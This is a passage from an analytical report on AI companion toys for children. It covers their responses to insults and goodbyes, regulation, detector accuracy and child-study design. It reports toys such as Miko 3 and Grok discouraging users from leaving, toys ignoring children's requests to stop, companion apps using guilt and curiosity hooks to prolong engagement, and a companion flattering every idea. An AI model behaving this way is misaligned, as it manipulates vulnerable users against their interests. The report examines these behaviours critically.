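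The children would need to keep the toys for a couple of months, since one session isn't enough to tell a habit from immediate imitation. Before and after that period, each child would play a mildly frustrating game with a sibling or friend, and another with an unfamiliar child. Observers who did not know which toy the child had would count insults, apologies and attempts to make up. Familiar and unfamiliar partners would be tested separately because Hiniker and colleagues found a gap between them. The observers would count conduct as well as polite words, since Wen and colleagues saw only the word carry over. Teachers could also rate the children, and repeating the games six months later would show whether any change lasted.

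Researchers could use the toys' logs to check whether the objections reduced insults to the toy. If they did, but the children treated one another just as before, the objections would have changed only how the children treated the toy. If children with cheerful toys became ruder to their siblings than children with silent ones, that would be the first good evidence of the harm parents fear.

Such a study would have to be much larger than anything described here. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16/*d*² children for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, where *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the normal spread of the scores). Detecting a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.5) would need 64 children per group. A small effect (*d* = 0.2) seems more likely, because a toy is a small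 part of a child's social life, and detecting it would need 400 children per group, or 1,600 for four groups.

Many children would also rarely insult their toy, so they would rarely hear the reply being tested. The researchers couldn't fairly solve this by telling children to be rude, but they could recruit families whose children already insult a smart speaker or a toy. That would make the effect easier to detect, though it would limit the findings to similar children.

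## Ending play, and the commercial pressure to prolong it

Many children rarely insult a toy, but every child stops playing with one, often several times a day. A toy that sounds sad when the child stops may get a few more minutes of play, and a maker that charges by the month has a reason to want that extra time. A display of discomfort can therefore most easily benefit the seller at the child's expense when the child is saying goodbye.

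### How toys answered a goodbye

In PIRG's 2025 tests, Murray and colleagues had testers tell three AI toys that the testers had to leave. Miko 3 and Curio's Grok sometimes discouraged them from leaving. Miko 3 answered one goodbye with "Oh, no. I really enjoy being with you", though it added that it would be there when the tester came back. It answered another goodbye by offering to come along. When a tester asked "Can I go now?", it looked scared, put its hands on its face and suggested that the tester ask it to make a square. Grok answered one tester with "Oh, no. Bummer" and proposed doing something fun together.

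The same toys also let testers leave without protest. Grok once signed off with "Catch you later, space explorer", and the bear Kumma said "That's ok" and that it was there whenever the tester wanted to talk. Murray and colleagues give examples but no counts, so their tests don't show how often a child would encounter the clingy responses.

Some of the worst replies look more like mistakes than sales tactics. When a tester told Miko 3 "I want to play with my friends", it started a nursery rhyme with a music video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether Miko had designed this to draw children back in. The software may have picked up the word "play" and treated the sentence as a request for a song. The suggestion about the square could likewise be a stock reply to speech the robot couldn't interpret. The effect on a child who is trying to leave is much the same either way, but a maker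 can remove a clingy line by rewriting the system prompt, whereas fixing a misunderstood goodbye requires better recognition of what children say when they leave.

When one tester asked Miko 3 how it would feel if she left, it said it would feel "very sad". This is less pushy than an unprompted complaint. But children do ask such questions, as they did in Xiao and colleagues' workshop, and a child who asks before leaving may be checking whether it is all right to go. A better reply would be, "I'm a toy, so I don't get lonely. Have fun with your friends."

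### When a child cannot make the toy stop

Children also had trouble switching toys off. In the University of Washington sessions, the adults introduced "go to sleep" as the phrase that ended a conversation with Curio's toys. Dangol and colleagues describe Elias trying "Go to bed", which did nothing, and then asking the toy to go to bed "for like two seconds", but it kept offering him things to do. He then said "go to sleep" inside a longer sentence, and the toy stopped only after an adult gave him more help. He said afterwards that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

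Saying the right words did not always stop a toy either. When a toy played a song that Nina, Sofia and Ivy disliked, they told it to stop, then repeated "go to sleep" more and more loudly while shaking it and banging on it. Shaking wakes a Curio toy, so they may have been restarting it. Joon first asked politely for a different song, then said "stop" several times. He and Malik preferred Alexa, which they said interrupts less.

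None of these toys pleaded with the children to stay, and there is no sign that Curio wanted the command to fail. But a toy that ignores "stop" holds a child's attention as surely as one that begs, and it sets a poor example of how to treat someone who has had enough. It also weakens any objection the toy might make, such as asking a child to stop name-calling, because the toy has just ignored the same request from the child.

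It is worse for a toy to miss a goodbye than to hear one by mistake. A child can restart a toy in a second or two, but has to struggle with one that keeps talking. A maker should therefore have the toy accept almost any plausible phrase, including "go to bed", "bye" and "be quiet", and provide a switch that works when speech recognition fails. Pretend play complicates this slightly. A child in the Cambridge study told Gabbo that it was time to go to sleep as part of a game, and a toy that shut down completely in response would end the game. It could instead say "Good night" and go quiet, which would suit both a child who was pretending and one who wanted peace.

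### Farewells in companion apps for adults

The most detailed evidence on emotional appeals when a user says goodbye comes from companion apps, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, mostly for adults. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model play a human user on six of these apps. After the companion had replied four times, the simulated user said a natural goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, 1,200 in all, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Several of the replies PIRG recorded fit the same categories.

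| Tactic | What the chatbot does | How it can sound in a toy |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "Ah, already?" (Grok) |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | "Before you go, guess what the dragon found!" (invented) |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts it | "I would feel very sad if you went away" (Miko 3, when asked) |
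| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that call for an answer | "Wait, where are you going? Who with?" (invented) |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if nobody had said it | Starting a nursery rhyme (Miko 3) |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back | "The bear grabs your sleeve!" (invented) |

Across five of the six apps, 37% of answers used at least one of these tactics, from about one in seven on Chai to nearly three in five on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, used none, so a companion app evidently can let people leave. The conversations were very short, which may have inflated the figures a little, since a person might also say "Already?" to someone who left after four replies.

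The researchers then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative farewells increased activity after people said goodbye by up to 14 times compared with neutral ones. The increase was from a low baseline, because people usually do almost nothing after saying goodbye. For example, if they sent one more message in every five conversations, a 14-fold increase would bring the average to just under three messages per conversation.

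People stayed out of curiosity, especially when the chatbot hinted at something they would miss, or because the reply made them angry and they wanted to answer it. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. A company that measures engagement (how long and how often people use its product) by counting messages will count the angry ones too. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated, to say they would stop using the app and to speak badly of it to others. These effects were strongest when the wording was needy or coercive.

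All the participants were adults, who could recognize a guilt trip and get annoyed. Young children may be less able to do so, and the children who made necklaces with QTRobot nearly always gave up a bead when the robot looked sad. On the other hand, children often walk away from toys without a word, and they are unlikely to stay with one when something more appealing is available. An experiment with children would need to measure whether they were upset as well as whether they stayed.

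The finding about curiosity is awkward for anyone who writes stories for toys. Hooks like "guess what the dragon found" were the most effective in the experiments and annoyed people less, yet a rule against sad goodbyes would not cover them. Cliffhangers are an ordinary pleasure of children's fiction, and nobody would ban them, but a toy should not introduce one after the child has said goodbye. It can say "We'll start at the bridge next time", which keeps the child's place in the story, without revealing that something is moving under the bridge.

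### Separating a limit from a hook

A display of discomfort, such as a sigh, can set a limit or keep a child playing. A designer can tell which by asking whose interest the display serves, whether it follows something the child did, and whether it ends when the child stops doing it.

| Behaviour | Whose interest it serves | Whether it follows something the child did | Whether it stops when the child stops |
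|---|---|---|---|
| Sad goodbye | The seller's | Only leaving, which is no offence | No. It ends if the child stays, and returns at the next goodbye |
| Pause after repeated insults | Mainly the child's | Yes | Yes, if the toy resumes by itself |
| Proposed break | The child's, if the toy then stays quiet | No. Time has passed | Nothing to stop, if the child can say no |

If a toy acts sad until a child gives up her plans to leave, it is inducing guilt, even if it speaks sweetly. The child has somewhere else to be and is entitled to go there. A maker could defend the sad goodbye by arguing that leaving is something the child did, and that the sadness stops as soon as she stops leaving. That is literally correct, which is why the child's interests have to be considered first.

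The pause is acceptable only if the toy resumes play by itself, without waiting for an apology. Even then, we can reasonably hope that the pause helps the child, but this is unproven.

A toy that proposes a break should not present it as discomfort. "I'm tired" would be untrue and would make the child feel she had to look after the toy. "We've been talking for half an hour. Want to build that castle for real?" is true and directs her to another activity. If a parent has set a timer, the toy can say so, and the child can then argue with someone who has the authority to change the answer. Breaks can also serve the seller. A toy with a monthly allowance of conversation might suggest a break to save the maker money, or follow it with an offer of more hours. The child is no worse off if a break also saves the maker money, but the offer fails the test.

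A toy can end play with a warm goodbye. People say "That was fun" to children who are leaving, and a toy that simply cut out might feel like a rejection to a four-year-old. The toy can express enjoyment but shouldn't ask the child to stay, so it can say "That was a good story. Bye!" without adding a question.

### What makers earn, and what they count

Some makers charge a subscription after the sale, so they earn more the longer a family keeps it. Miko charges $14.99 a month, or $99 a year, for Miko Max, which unlocks extra content on Miko 3. The chatbot in Alilo's rabbit costs $4.99 a month, according to Daily Voice. At Miko's monthly price, the average subscription would last ten months and bring in about $150 if a tenth of subscribers cancelled each month, or twenty months and about $300 if a twentieth did. Parents are slower to cancel when their child is attached to a toy, so even a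 maker with no bad intentions gains from that attachment.

Common Sense Media objects to this link between attachment and payment. Its assessment found that some companies promote their toys as always-available companions but limit free use to 30 hours a month, about an hour a day. When a child reaches the limit, the parent can either pay for more time or explain why the toy is no longer available. Dangol and colleagues showed children a similar problem in one of their comic strips, where a toy forgets the child's friends and then asks for a paid plan to extend its memory. They invented the scene as something that might soon happen.

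A toy's maker pays for speech recognition and the language model each time the child speaks, so a toy sold for a one-time payment becomes less profitable the more a child uses it. That should weaken the pressure to prolong play, but a company may still want high usage to show to investors or to persuade families to buy something later.

Miko 3 has several features that encourage more use without any show of feeling. It gives a "Daily Bonus" of gems for each day a child plays. The child can trade gems for stickers, and the sticker list also shows, greyed out, the ones still to earn. After each exchange, Miko 3 suggests four more things to do. The last suggestion was sometimes for paid content, such as "Please open Disney Stories", and appeared whether or not the family subscribed. Murray and colleagues point out that a frustrated child might then ask a parent to sign up. Curio's toys have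 no gems, but they sometimes answered requests for music by sending children to the company's app, which Joon and Malik described as "advertising".

A toy can end up with a manipulative goodbye without anyone intending it. Suppose a maker tests two versions of a farewell on children who usually play for 20 minutes. If the sadder version keeps 30 in every 100 children playing for another five minutes, the average session rises by 7.5%, to 21.5 minutes. A team that judges its work by session length will keep the sadder version, though it can't tell from that figure whether those 30 children were having fun or felt unable to leave. It would be fairer to count the children still talking to the toy two minutes after they first said goodbye, and to treat a high number as a fault.

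### Parents as the buyers

Children use these toys, but adults buy, review and return them. In Common Sense Media's survey of 1,004 parents, 79% were concerned about difficulty setting limits on a child's use of AI toy companions. A toy that stops when asked should therefore appeal to most buyers. A parent who has to pull a crying child away from a toy at bedtime has a good reason to return it.

This check on makers works only if parents know what the toy says. If a toy says a sad goodbye in a child's bedroom, the parent may notice only that the child adores the toy, and give it a good review. Curio keeps transcripts of conversations for 90 days, and parents can read them to see how the toy answers "I have to go now", though it would be quicker to say this to the toy themselves.

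In response to critics, a Curio spokesperson told Education Week that the company designs its products with "parent permission and control at the center". Parental control matters for what the toy may discuss and who can read the transcripts. It helps much less when a child wants to stop playing, because the child is usually the only person there and has to be the one in control.

A maker may also fear that a toy that objects, or lets children leave easily, will lose customers to one that does neither. Evidence from related products is mixed. Adults in Cheng and colleagues' experiment were more willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them, but when Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose, nearly half preferred a neutral or challenging one. Shelly, the robot tortoise, kept children interested provided its pauses were short. The companion apps' clingy farewells kept adults talking for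 longer but made them more inclined to quit the apps.

These all measure interest or intention, not toy sales. A company could learn more from its own customers by giving otherwise identical toys different goodbyes, with parents' consent, and comparing how many families were still using them, and still content, after three months. If the companion-app results hold for families, the toy with the plain goodbye might look worse in the first week but better after three months.

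### California's rules for chatbots and toys

California came close to regulating this directly. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of SB 243, the state's companion-chatbot bill, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent two practices. One was giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, and the other was encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". A California State Assembly analysis describes the aim as preventing strategies that maximize engagement by manipulating users emotionally. Miko 3 gives out gems predictably, once a day, so the rule on unpredictable rewards probably wouldn't have covered them, but the broader rule probably would have. A chatbot that begged a user to stay would have been an obvious example of what the bill aimed to prevent.

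Legislators dropped both provisions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, contains nothing about emotional manipulation or guilt. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the operator must disclose that the user is talking to AI. During a continuing interaction, the operator must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. A child who played with a toy for twenty minutes, six times a day, could spend two hours with it and never hear the reminder, and the law would not regulate how the toy responded to any of the six goodbyes.

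A newer law, SB 1119, will replace these duties. According to its official digest, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the bill deletes the requirements for known minors. From July 2027, operators must instead assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and must submit to independent child safety audits. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law also imposes time limits for minors and that OpenAI supported it. A time limit would end long sessions whatever the chatbot said, but the chatbot could still make a child feel bad about ending a short one unless an auditor treated that as a harm.

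California's SB 867 bans the sale of conversational AI toys until 2031. The text reproduced by GovBuddy gives no start date, but California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after they are enacted, which fits reports that the ban begins in January 2027. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The ban covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, so a maker could try to escape it by removing the toy's memory. Miko might argue that its Miko 3 sustains no relationship because it doesn't remember past interactions, but the company's website made that argument harder by describing the robot as "built to be your new best friend". A toy without memory can still look scared when a child leaves, because that takes only one exchange.

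### Rules elsewhere, and Amazon's screening

The European Union's new toy safety regulation, which applies from August 2030, extends manufacturers' safety duties to children's psychological and mental health. It doesn't list phrases that toys may not use, so manufacturers have to work out whether a toy that pleads for more play is a risk. The Union's AI Act already bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age to distort their behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Getting a child to play with a toy rabbit for five more minutes would hardly count as significant harm, but leading a child to refuse to go to school for fear that the rabbit would be lonely might.

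In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI that deal more directly with ending a conversation. They cover services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft forbids emotional manipulation and bars providers from making dependence a design goal. Providers must remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and they need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. They must also provide an easy way out and stop promptly when a user asks to leave, for instance with a button or a keyword.

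That requirement addresses Elias's problem better than anything in the Californian laws, but a toy might satisfy it with a single keyword. If the toy stopped only for "go to sleep", a six-year-old who said "go to bed" would not be able to stop it. The rule therefore protects children only if regulators interpret it to include the words children actually use.

Retailers can act faster than legislators. Amazon requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys, and says they must also meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compares this screening to the kind Amazon might usually reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. According to Giella, Fairplay counted toys from eight brands among those removed, including Miko, Curio and Alilo, but said that a few others had been missed. KQED reports that Amazon will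 not sell the toys in California once the state's ban begins.

AI companions for adults stayed on sale, so whether a product is removed depends largely on how its seller labels it. Before the removals, child-safety groups had found listings that promoted toys for children as young as 3 while giving age settings of 16 to 18. Amazon also did not specify its additional requirements in its statement. If they cover only explicit content and data, a toy could pass and still plead with a child not to leave. Checking for this would take little work. An examiner could say goodbye to the toy a few dozen times, in the words a child would use, and record its replies.

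## Building the behaviour and testing it with children

An examiner can check how a toy handles goodbyes by saying goodbye to it. Checking how it handles insults is harder, because the toy must first detect that a child has said something hostile and meant it. If it mistakes a harmless remark for an insult, it tells off a child who did nothing wrong.

A toy that can object has to detect what the child said or did, judge whether the child was pretending, choose how strongly to respond, word the response and then return to normal. Occasionally it should also tell a parent. Most of the difficulty is in the first two steps.

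### Hearing the child correctly

Engineers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the speaker said. *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition* (Li, 2026) tested an NVIDIA recogniser on English-speaking children before and after extra training on children's speech.

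| Age | Word error rate as supplied | After training on children's speech |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 58% | About 37% |
| 5 to 7 | 34% | About 15% |
| 8 to 11 | 15% | About 8% |

Age does not explain all of the difference. The younger children said single words and short phrases, while those aged 8 to 11 mostly read aloud, and only 13 children in the test were 3 or 4. The rates still give a rough idea of how often a toy would misunderstand. If every word had the same, independent chance of error, a five-word sentence would be recognised correctly about 44% of the time at a 15% error rate (0.85⁵), and 10% of the time at 37% (0.63⁵).

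Some systems make fewer errors with young children's speech. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes two studies of preschoolers with error rates of 15% and 18%, compared with 57.8% for older software in a similar setting. The newer method first identifies who is speaking and then transcribes only the stretches with speech, because the recogniser it uses, OpenAI's Whisper, tends to produce words when nobody is talking. A toy also needs to identify who is speaking. In the Cambridge study, Gabbo mistook parents' voices for the child's, according to *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. A toy that did this might scold a child for a parent's swearing.

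Speech recognition can also turn a harmless word into an offensive one. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, ran about 7,000 videos from children's YouTube channels through transcription services from Google and Amazon. The software turned "crab" into "crap" and, in a sentence about a soft toy, turned "fluffy" into an obscenity. It often assigned high confidence to such errors. These were 2022 systems transcribing videos, but children will often say "fluffy" to a plush toy. Language models could correct some of the errors, so before objecting, a toy could check whether a similar-sounding harmless word fits the sentence better.

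Tone of voice is another clue. *ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on many kinds of sounds that children make. The best model scored 0.89 out of 1 at sorting children's speech into angry, happy, neutral and sad, while a version of Whisper scored 0.53. But tone can mislead, because a child may sound furious while pretending to be a pirate or cheerful while calling a toy stupid.

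The toy should not guess the child's age from their voice. In one test in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), Google's Gemini missed children's ages by 1.5 years on average, while guessing 7 for every child would have missed by only 1.1. A parent can enter the age during set-up instead.

### How often the toy would accuse an innocent child

Hostile remarks are rare, as unsafe requests are, so most of a toy's objections can be mistakes even if its detector is fairly accurate. Suppose a child says 200 things to a toy and 4 of them are hostile. If the detector catches 90% of the hostile remarks and wrongly flags 5% of the other 196, it will produce on average 3.6 correct detections and 9.8 false alarms. Nearly three in four of the toy's objections will be mistakes.

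| Detector | Hostile remarks caught, of 4 | Harmless remarks flagged, of 196 | Share of objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% (illustrative) | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% (illustrative) | 3.6 | 1.0 | 79% |
| Catches 68%, wrongly flags 1% (Roblox's rates for English) | 2.7 | 2.0 | 58% |

The last row applies a real detector's accuracy to the same imaginary child. The gaming platform Roblox uses software to find abuse in players' voice chat, and has released a version anyone can download. *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports that the software catches 61% of violations across languages when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless speech. The figure for English is 67.9%. The software was trained on players talking to each other, so it might do worse with a five-year-old talking to a rabbit.

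If 4 of every 200 remarks are hostile and the detector catches 90% of them, the toy's objections will be right more often than wrong only if it flags fewer than about 1.8% of harmless remarks (3.6 ÷ 196). This average hides the effect on the children who suffer most from false alarms. A child who is never hostile will still get about ten mistaken objections in 200 remarks if the toy flags 5% of harmless remarks, and about one if it flags 0.5%.

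A maker can reduce false alarms by making the detector more cautious, but it will then miss more insults. This is usually worthwhile, because a missed insult just gets an ordinary reply. If the detector caught only half of the hostile remarks but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, about 91% of the toy's objections would be correct. The same reasoning doesn't apply to detecting danger, because missing a child who is in trouble can be far worse than asking an unnecessary question.

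### Judging whether the child is pretending

Oh and colleagues define pretend play as children acting as if an object, person or situation were different from reality. They report that it becomes common between the ages of two and three, so practically every child old enough for an AI toy will do it.

Children often show that they are pretending before they say something that sounds hostile. A child may have given the toy a part ("you be the dragon"), described a place or started talking as somebody else. Before the toy replies, the maker can therefore give a language model the last few minutes of conversation and ask it whether the child is pretending.

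The extra question takes time, which matters most for a toy that works offline. Gupta and Hsu (2026), in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices*, built a children's companion called Hanna that runs entirely on a small computer. Hanna could not make several requests to its language model in a row without keeping the child waiting too long, so when it first meets a child, it uses one request both to extract the child's name and to write a reply. The small model sometimes asked for information the child had already given. A maker who combined the judgement about pretence with the reply in one request would have to check for similar mistakes.

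A remark can also be both pretence and a sincere complaint. When Elias and Owen put their toy under arrest, they were playing police and also wanted it to be quiet. The toy could have satisfied both wishes by saying "Yes, officer" and falling silent.

If the software can't tell whether a child is playing, it should assume so. Missing a real insult does little harm, but treating a game as an insult spoils the game and wrongly accuses the child. The exception is again anything that suggests a real person may be in danger.

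### Choosing a response and wording it

Once the toy has a judgement, it needs a small set of responses to choose from.

| Situation | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The child is playing, or probably playing | Play along | "You'll never catch this pirate!" |
| The child is complaining about a mistake | Fix the mistake | "I got that wrong. Which song did you want?" |
| The child is clearly name-calling outside a game | State a limit once | "No name-calling in this game. Your turn." |
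| The name-calling continues | Announce a short pause | "I'm going to stop for a minute. Then we can play." |
| Somebody may be in danger | Stop and send the child to an adult | "Stop the game. Go and get a grown-up now." |

Designers can use a running score that fades with time, like the mall robot's anger level, to determine when the toy should pause. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) describes a system that warns players first and takes stronger action if they persist. The company says that abuse reports per hour of speech in the United States fell by more than half after it introduced the abuse detector and notifications. It gives no comparison group, and the players were abusing real people, so this is only weak support for using the same approach in a toy.

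The language model can write the first two situations' replies, since these depend on the details of the game or the mistake. For the other three, the maker would do better to write a few lines in advance, as Hello Barbie's writers did. An adult can then approve every objection, and the model cannot add that the remark made it sad. However, children may find a repeated line funny and try to trigger it. Writing several versions with the same meaning would help a little.

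### A prompt with no room for disagreement

Published system prompts for children's companions are rare, but Gupta and Hsu include theirs in full. They tell the model that it is a friend to the child and must "Always be positive, kind, and supportive". The model should avoid "scary, violent, or upsetting topics" and use a warm, playful tone. If a child asks about something unsafe, it should gently redirect the child towards play.

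The prompt allows soft refusal but hardly any pushback. Suppose a child says that nobody may sit with Maya at lunch. Objecting would be kind to Maya, but the child might not find it positive or supportive, and the topic is upsetting. The instruction to redirect doesn't clearly apply either, because the plan is unkind rather than unsafe. The model can most easily follow all its instructions by saying something pleasant and changing the subject. The prompt also doesn't cover insults or what to do when a child wants to stop.

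In Gupta and Hsu's sample conversation, the companion calls a simulated 11-year-old's idea or ending "wonderful" in three consecutive replies. Her ideas about a tide pool are harmless, so the praise does no damage, but it doesn't help her tell her better ideas from her weaker ones. Gupta and Hsu graded the companion on how natural its conversation was and how well it remembered the child. They did not test whether it could disagree, so any claim about how the prompt would make it respond to an unkind plan is an inference from the prompt's wording.

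A maker could replace "always be positive" with narrower instructions, for example:

- Be kind in how you speak, including when you disagree.
- If the child plans to hurt or exclude somebody, say that you won't help, give the reason and ask what happened.
- If the child says something false, say what you think and suggest a way to check.
- Never say or imply that you are hurt, sad or lonely, except as a character in a game the child has started.
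- When the child wants to stop, say a short goodbye and ask nothing.

Gupta and Hsu's limit of two short sentences per reply is worth keeping, because a long objection from a toy becomes a lecture. The new instructions might make the model disagree too often, so the maker should test them on harmless conversations as well as unkind ones.

### Returning to normal

After a pause, the toy should carry on with the game as if nothing had happened, which depends partly on what it remembers. Between conversations, Gupta and Hsu's companion writes a personality profile of the child, including scores for traits such as agreeableness, merges it with the previous profile, and uses the result in later replies. If a child insulted such a toy for one afternoon, her profile could describe her as disagreeable, and the toy might treat her that way for weeks.

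The profile may not be accurate. The simulated girl's character description made her outgoing, imaginative and sometimes scattered, but the companion recorded her as organised and gave her an introverted personality type. Across the tests, about 77% of the information it stored was correct. A toy can keep a count of recent insults for as long as it needs to decide whether to pause, then delete the count, and there is no good reason to save the insults in its long-term memory.

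### Telling a parent

Most parents do not want to read everything their child and the chatbot say. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), the most common request, for children of every age group, was an alert when something concerning came up. Sending an alert for every insult would meet this request poorly, because with the first detector in the table, a parent would get about 13 alerts per 200 remarks and soon stop looking at them.

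The toy should send alerts only for signs that the child or someone else may be in danger, and a person at the company should check how often the alerts are wrong. The maker also needs advice from child-protection specialists on who should receive an alert, in case the child is afraid of a parent. Parents who are curious about name-calling can look at a weekly summary.

Children need to know in advance that a toy may reveal some secrets. When Dangol and colleagues asked children to finish a comic about a toy that reveals a secret, one child, Ivy, thought the toy should apologise, and imagined leaving it alone in the playroom and never telling it a secret again. During set-up, and again if a child offers a secret, a toy can say, "I can't keep secrets about people getting hurt. A grown-up might need to help." Some children will then tell the toy less, which may be fine if they tell a person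 instead.

### Who sets the toy's limits

The maker, the parent and the child all have a claim to decide how a toy behaves. In a workable division, the maker sets rules on danger, goodbyes and honesty about feelings that nobody can switch off. Parents decide which topics the toy leaves to the family and how strict it is about language. The child chooses the character and makes the rules of the games.

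Xiao and colleagues let the 76 children in their workshop do much of this. Their web tool, ToyTalk (not the company that worked on Hello Barbie), had questions about the toy's character, as well as controls for confidence, transparency, formality and assertiveness. The paper does not report how children set the assertiveness control, so we don't know whether they wanted toys that pushed back.

In their written descriptions, 48 of the 71 children whose designs the researchers could analyse wanted a warm toy, using words such as kind and friendly, and 29 wanted a playful one. Seventeen described a bolder toy, such as a brave or outgoing one. Besides the rules against rudeness and harm described earlier, some children added rules against cheating or frightening anyone. One child also included the rule "Correct me if my question has a mistake", which the workshop's lessons on AI errors may have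 prompted.

ToyTalk placed its own safety instructions before the child's in the system prompt, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them.

The children noticed when a toy stopped being the character they had made. The researchers found 58 episodes, involving 30 children, in which a toy did something the child didn't expect. In 36 of them, the toy forgot something or contradicted its identity, and in 34 of those 36 the child tried to correct it by talking. One child told a toy that had got its own name wrong, "Your name is Will", then asked for its name again to see whether the correction had worked. Only three of the 58 episodes led a child to change the toy's settings and test it again. In one, a toy designed as a fisherman denied being one, so the child rewrote its purpose, asked "What about now?" and, when that failed, rewrote it again.

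A child who has designed a kind, funny dragon may likewise think a sudden telling-off from it is a fault and try to fix it. The toy could avoid this by using the child's own rule. If she wrote that her dragon must not say mean words, it could ask, "You made a rule about mean words. Is it for both of us?" She may say no, so the maker has to decide beforehand whether to accept that answer. Accepting it seems fair when the words hurt nobody. Nobody has tried this, but a pilot could easily include it.

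### A pilot with a hidden operator

The first test with children should be a Wizard of Oz pilot, in which a hidden operator chooses from the toy's prepared replies. Because the pilot doesn't use speech recognition, the designers can rule it out as the cause if children react badly to a reply.

*Calling for Backup* (Parreira, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model for testing with children. In the study, 59 children in Portugal, aged 8 to 10, talked to a simple robot called Simon, which a researcher controlled. Simon told each child to ask it to call the researcher, but when the child asked, it answered three times that it did not understand. Guardians had given written consent, the children knew they could quit, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

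On video, the children mostly looked confused after the first failure and frustrated by the third. After the second failure, more of them ignored Simon or looked for an adult. But their answers to five questions, including how much they trusted Simon and wanted to be its friend, did not change significantly between before and after. A maker who only asked children whether they liked the toy could miss similar frustration, so the pilot needs video as well as questions.

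About a dozen children in each of two age groups, 6 to 8 and 9 to 12, would be enough to find the worst problems. Children aged 4 and 5 could take part separately, with a parent beside them and no replies in which the toy seems hurt. Nobody should tell a child to be rude. Instead, the toy can make a few ordinary mistakes, as Simon did, and the researchers can watch how the children react.

The pilot should also include a deliberate false alarm, because the finished toy will produce real ones. Once in each session, the operator has the toy say "No name-calling" after a harmless remark. The toy corrects itself within seconds by saying, "I heard you wrong. You didn't say anything bad." Some children will laugh or argue. Others may go quiet or apologise for something they didn't do, which would show the designers that a mistaken objection can upset a child.

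Parents give consent, but the child must also agree, which researchers call assent. Dangol and colleagues used materials suited to the children's ages and told families that they could withdraw at any time. A six-year-old may find it hard to tell an adult that she wants to stop, so she could practise holding up a red card to signal this before the session. The researchers should also stop if she turns away or falls silent.

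Afterwards, they should introduce the hidden operator and let the child make the toy talk. They should tell every child that the toy has no feelings to hurt and that the adults caused the false alarm. Calling the parents the next day would show whether a child who had seemed fine was worried at bedtime.

### Comparing three kinds of reply

If the pilot goes well, researchers can run a larger experiment that randomly assigns children to hear a cheerful reply, a rule or an expression of discomfort, keeping the toy's voice, games and mistakes the same. They should start with the oldest children and move to the 6-to-8 group only if the discomfort reply hasn't badly upset anyone. The case for trying that reply on children under 6 is too weak to justify the risk.

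| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Distress | Observers watch video without sound, so that they don't know which reply the child heard, and note crying, freezing or looking for an adult |
| Repeated insults | Count hostile remarks in the ten minutes after the toy's first reply |
| Understanding of what the toy is | Ask before and after whether words can hurt the toy |
| Ease of stopping | Time the child from the first attempt to leave until the child has left, and note any return to comfort the toy |
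| Behaviour with a peer | Watch a short, mildly frustrating game with another child |

Young children may struggle with direct questions about a toy's feelings. The Cambridge researchers used drawing to support their interviews, and drawing would work here too.

The researchers can leave out the children who never insult the toy and still make a fair comparison, because the three toys behave identically until the first insult. This requires recruiting more children, though. If a third of children insulted the toy and the researchers needed 64 such children for each reply, they would have to recruit 192 children per reply, or 576 in all.

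Even then, the test could miss rare harm. If none of 64 children became seriously distressed, the true rate could still be as high as about 5% (roughly 3 ÷ 64, a standard approximation for the upper limit). The game with a peer can also give only an early warning, because a much larger experiment is needed to show whether children carry a habit over into how they treat other children.

### Long conversations and ordinary homes

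Models drift from their instructions over long conversations, so a toy that states a rule properly after five minutes may apologise to the child instead after fifty. Before any child has a long session, the maker should have adults and simulated children talk to the toy for an hour at a time and insult it at different points, and should then compare its replies.

Simulated children cost little to use but are unconvincing. Gupta and Hsu had one of Anthropic's Claude models play the child, and they admit that its replies were often too long and sophisticated. After one simulated child went to bed, it answered every further message by describing its peaceful breathing. In the printed description, the 11-year-old also hates conflict, so she would be a poor choice for testing insults. A maker can write a ruder character, but it will still not mumble, shout over the toy or get bored as a real child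 does.

The last step is a home trial, with perhaps 30 families for eight weeks. The language model should stay the same throughout, or the team won't be able to tell whether the child or the software has changed. Siblings and visiting friends will end up in the recordings, so their families have to agree as well. A researcher should check every objection the toy makes, plus a random sample of the remarks it let pass to estimate how many insults it missed. The team also needs a plan, made with child-protection specialists, for what to do if a recording suggests that somebody is harming a child.

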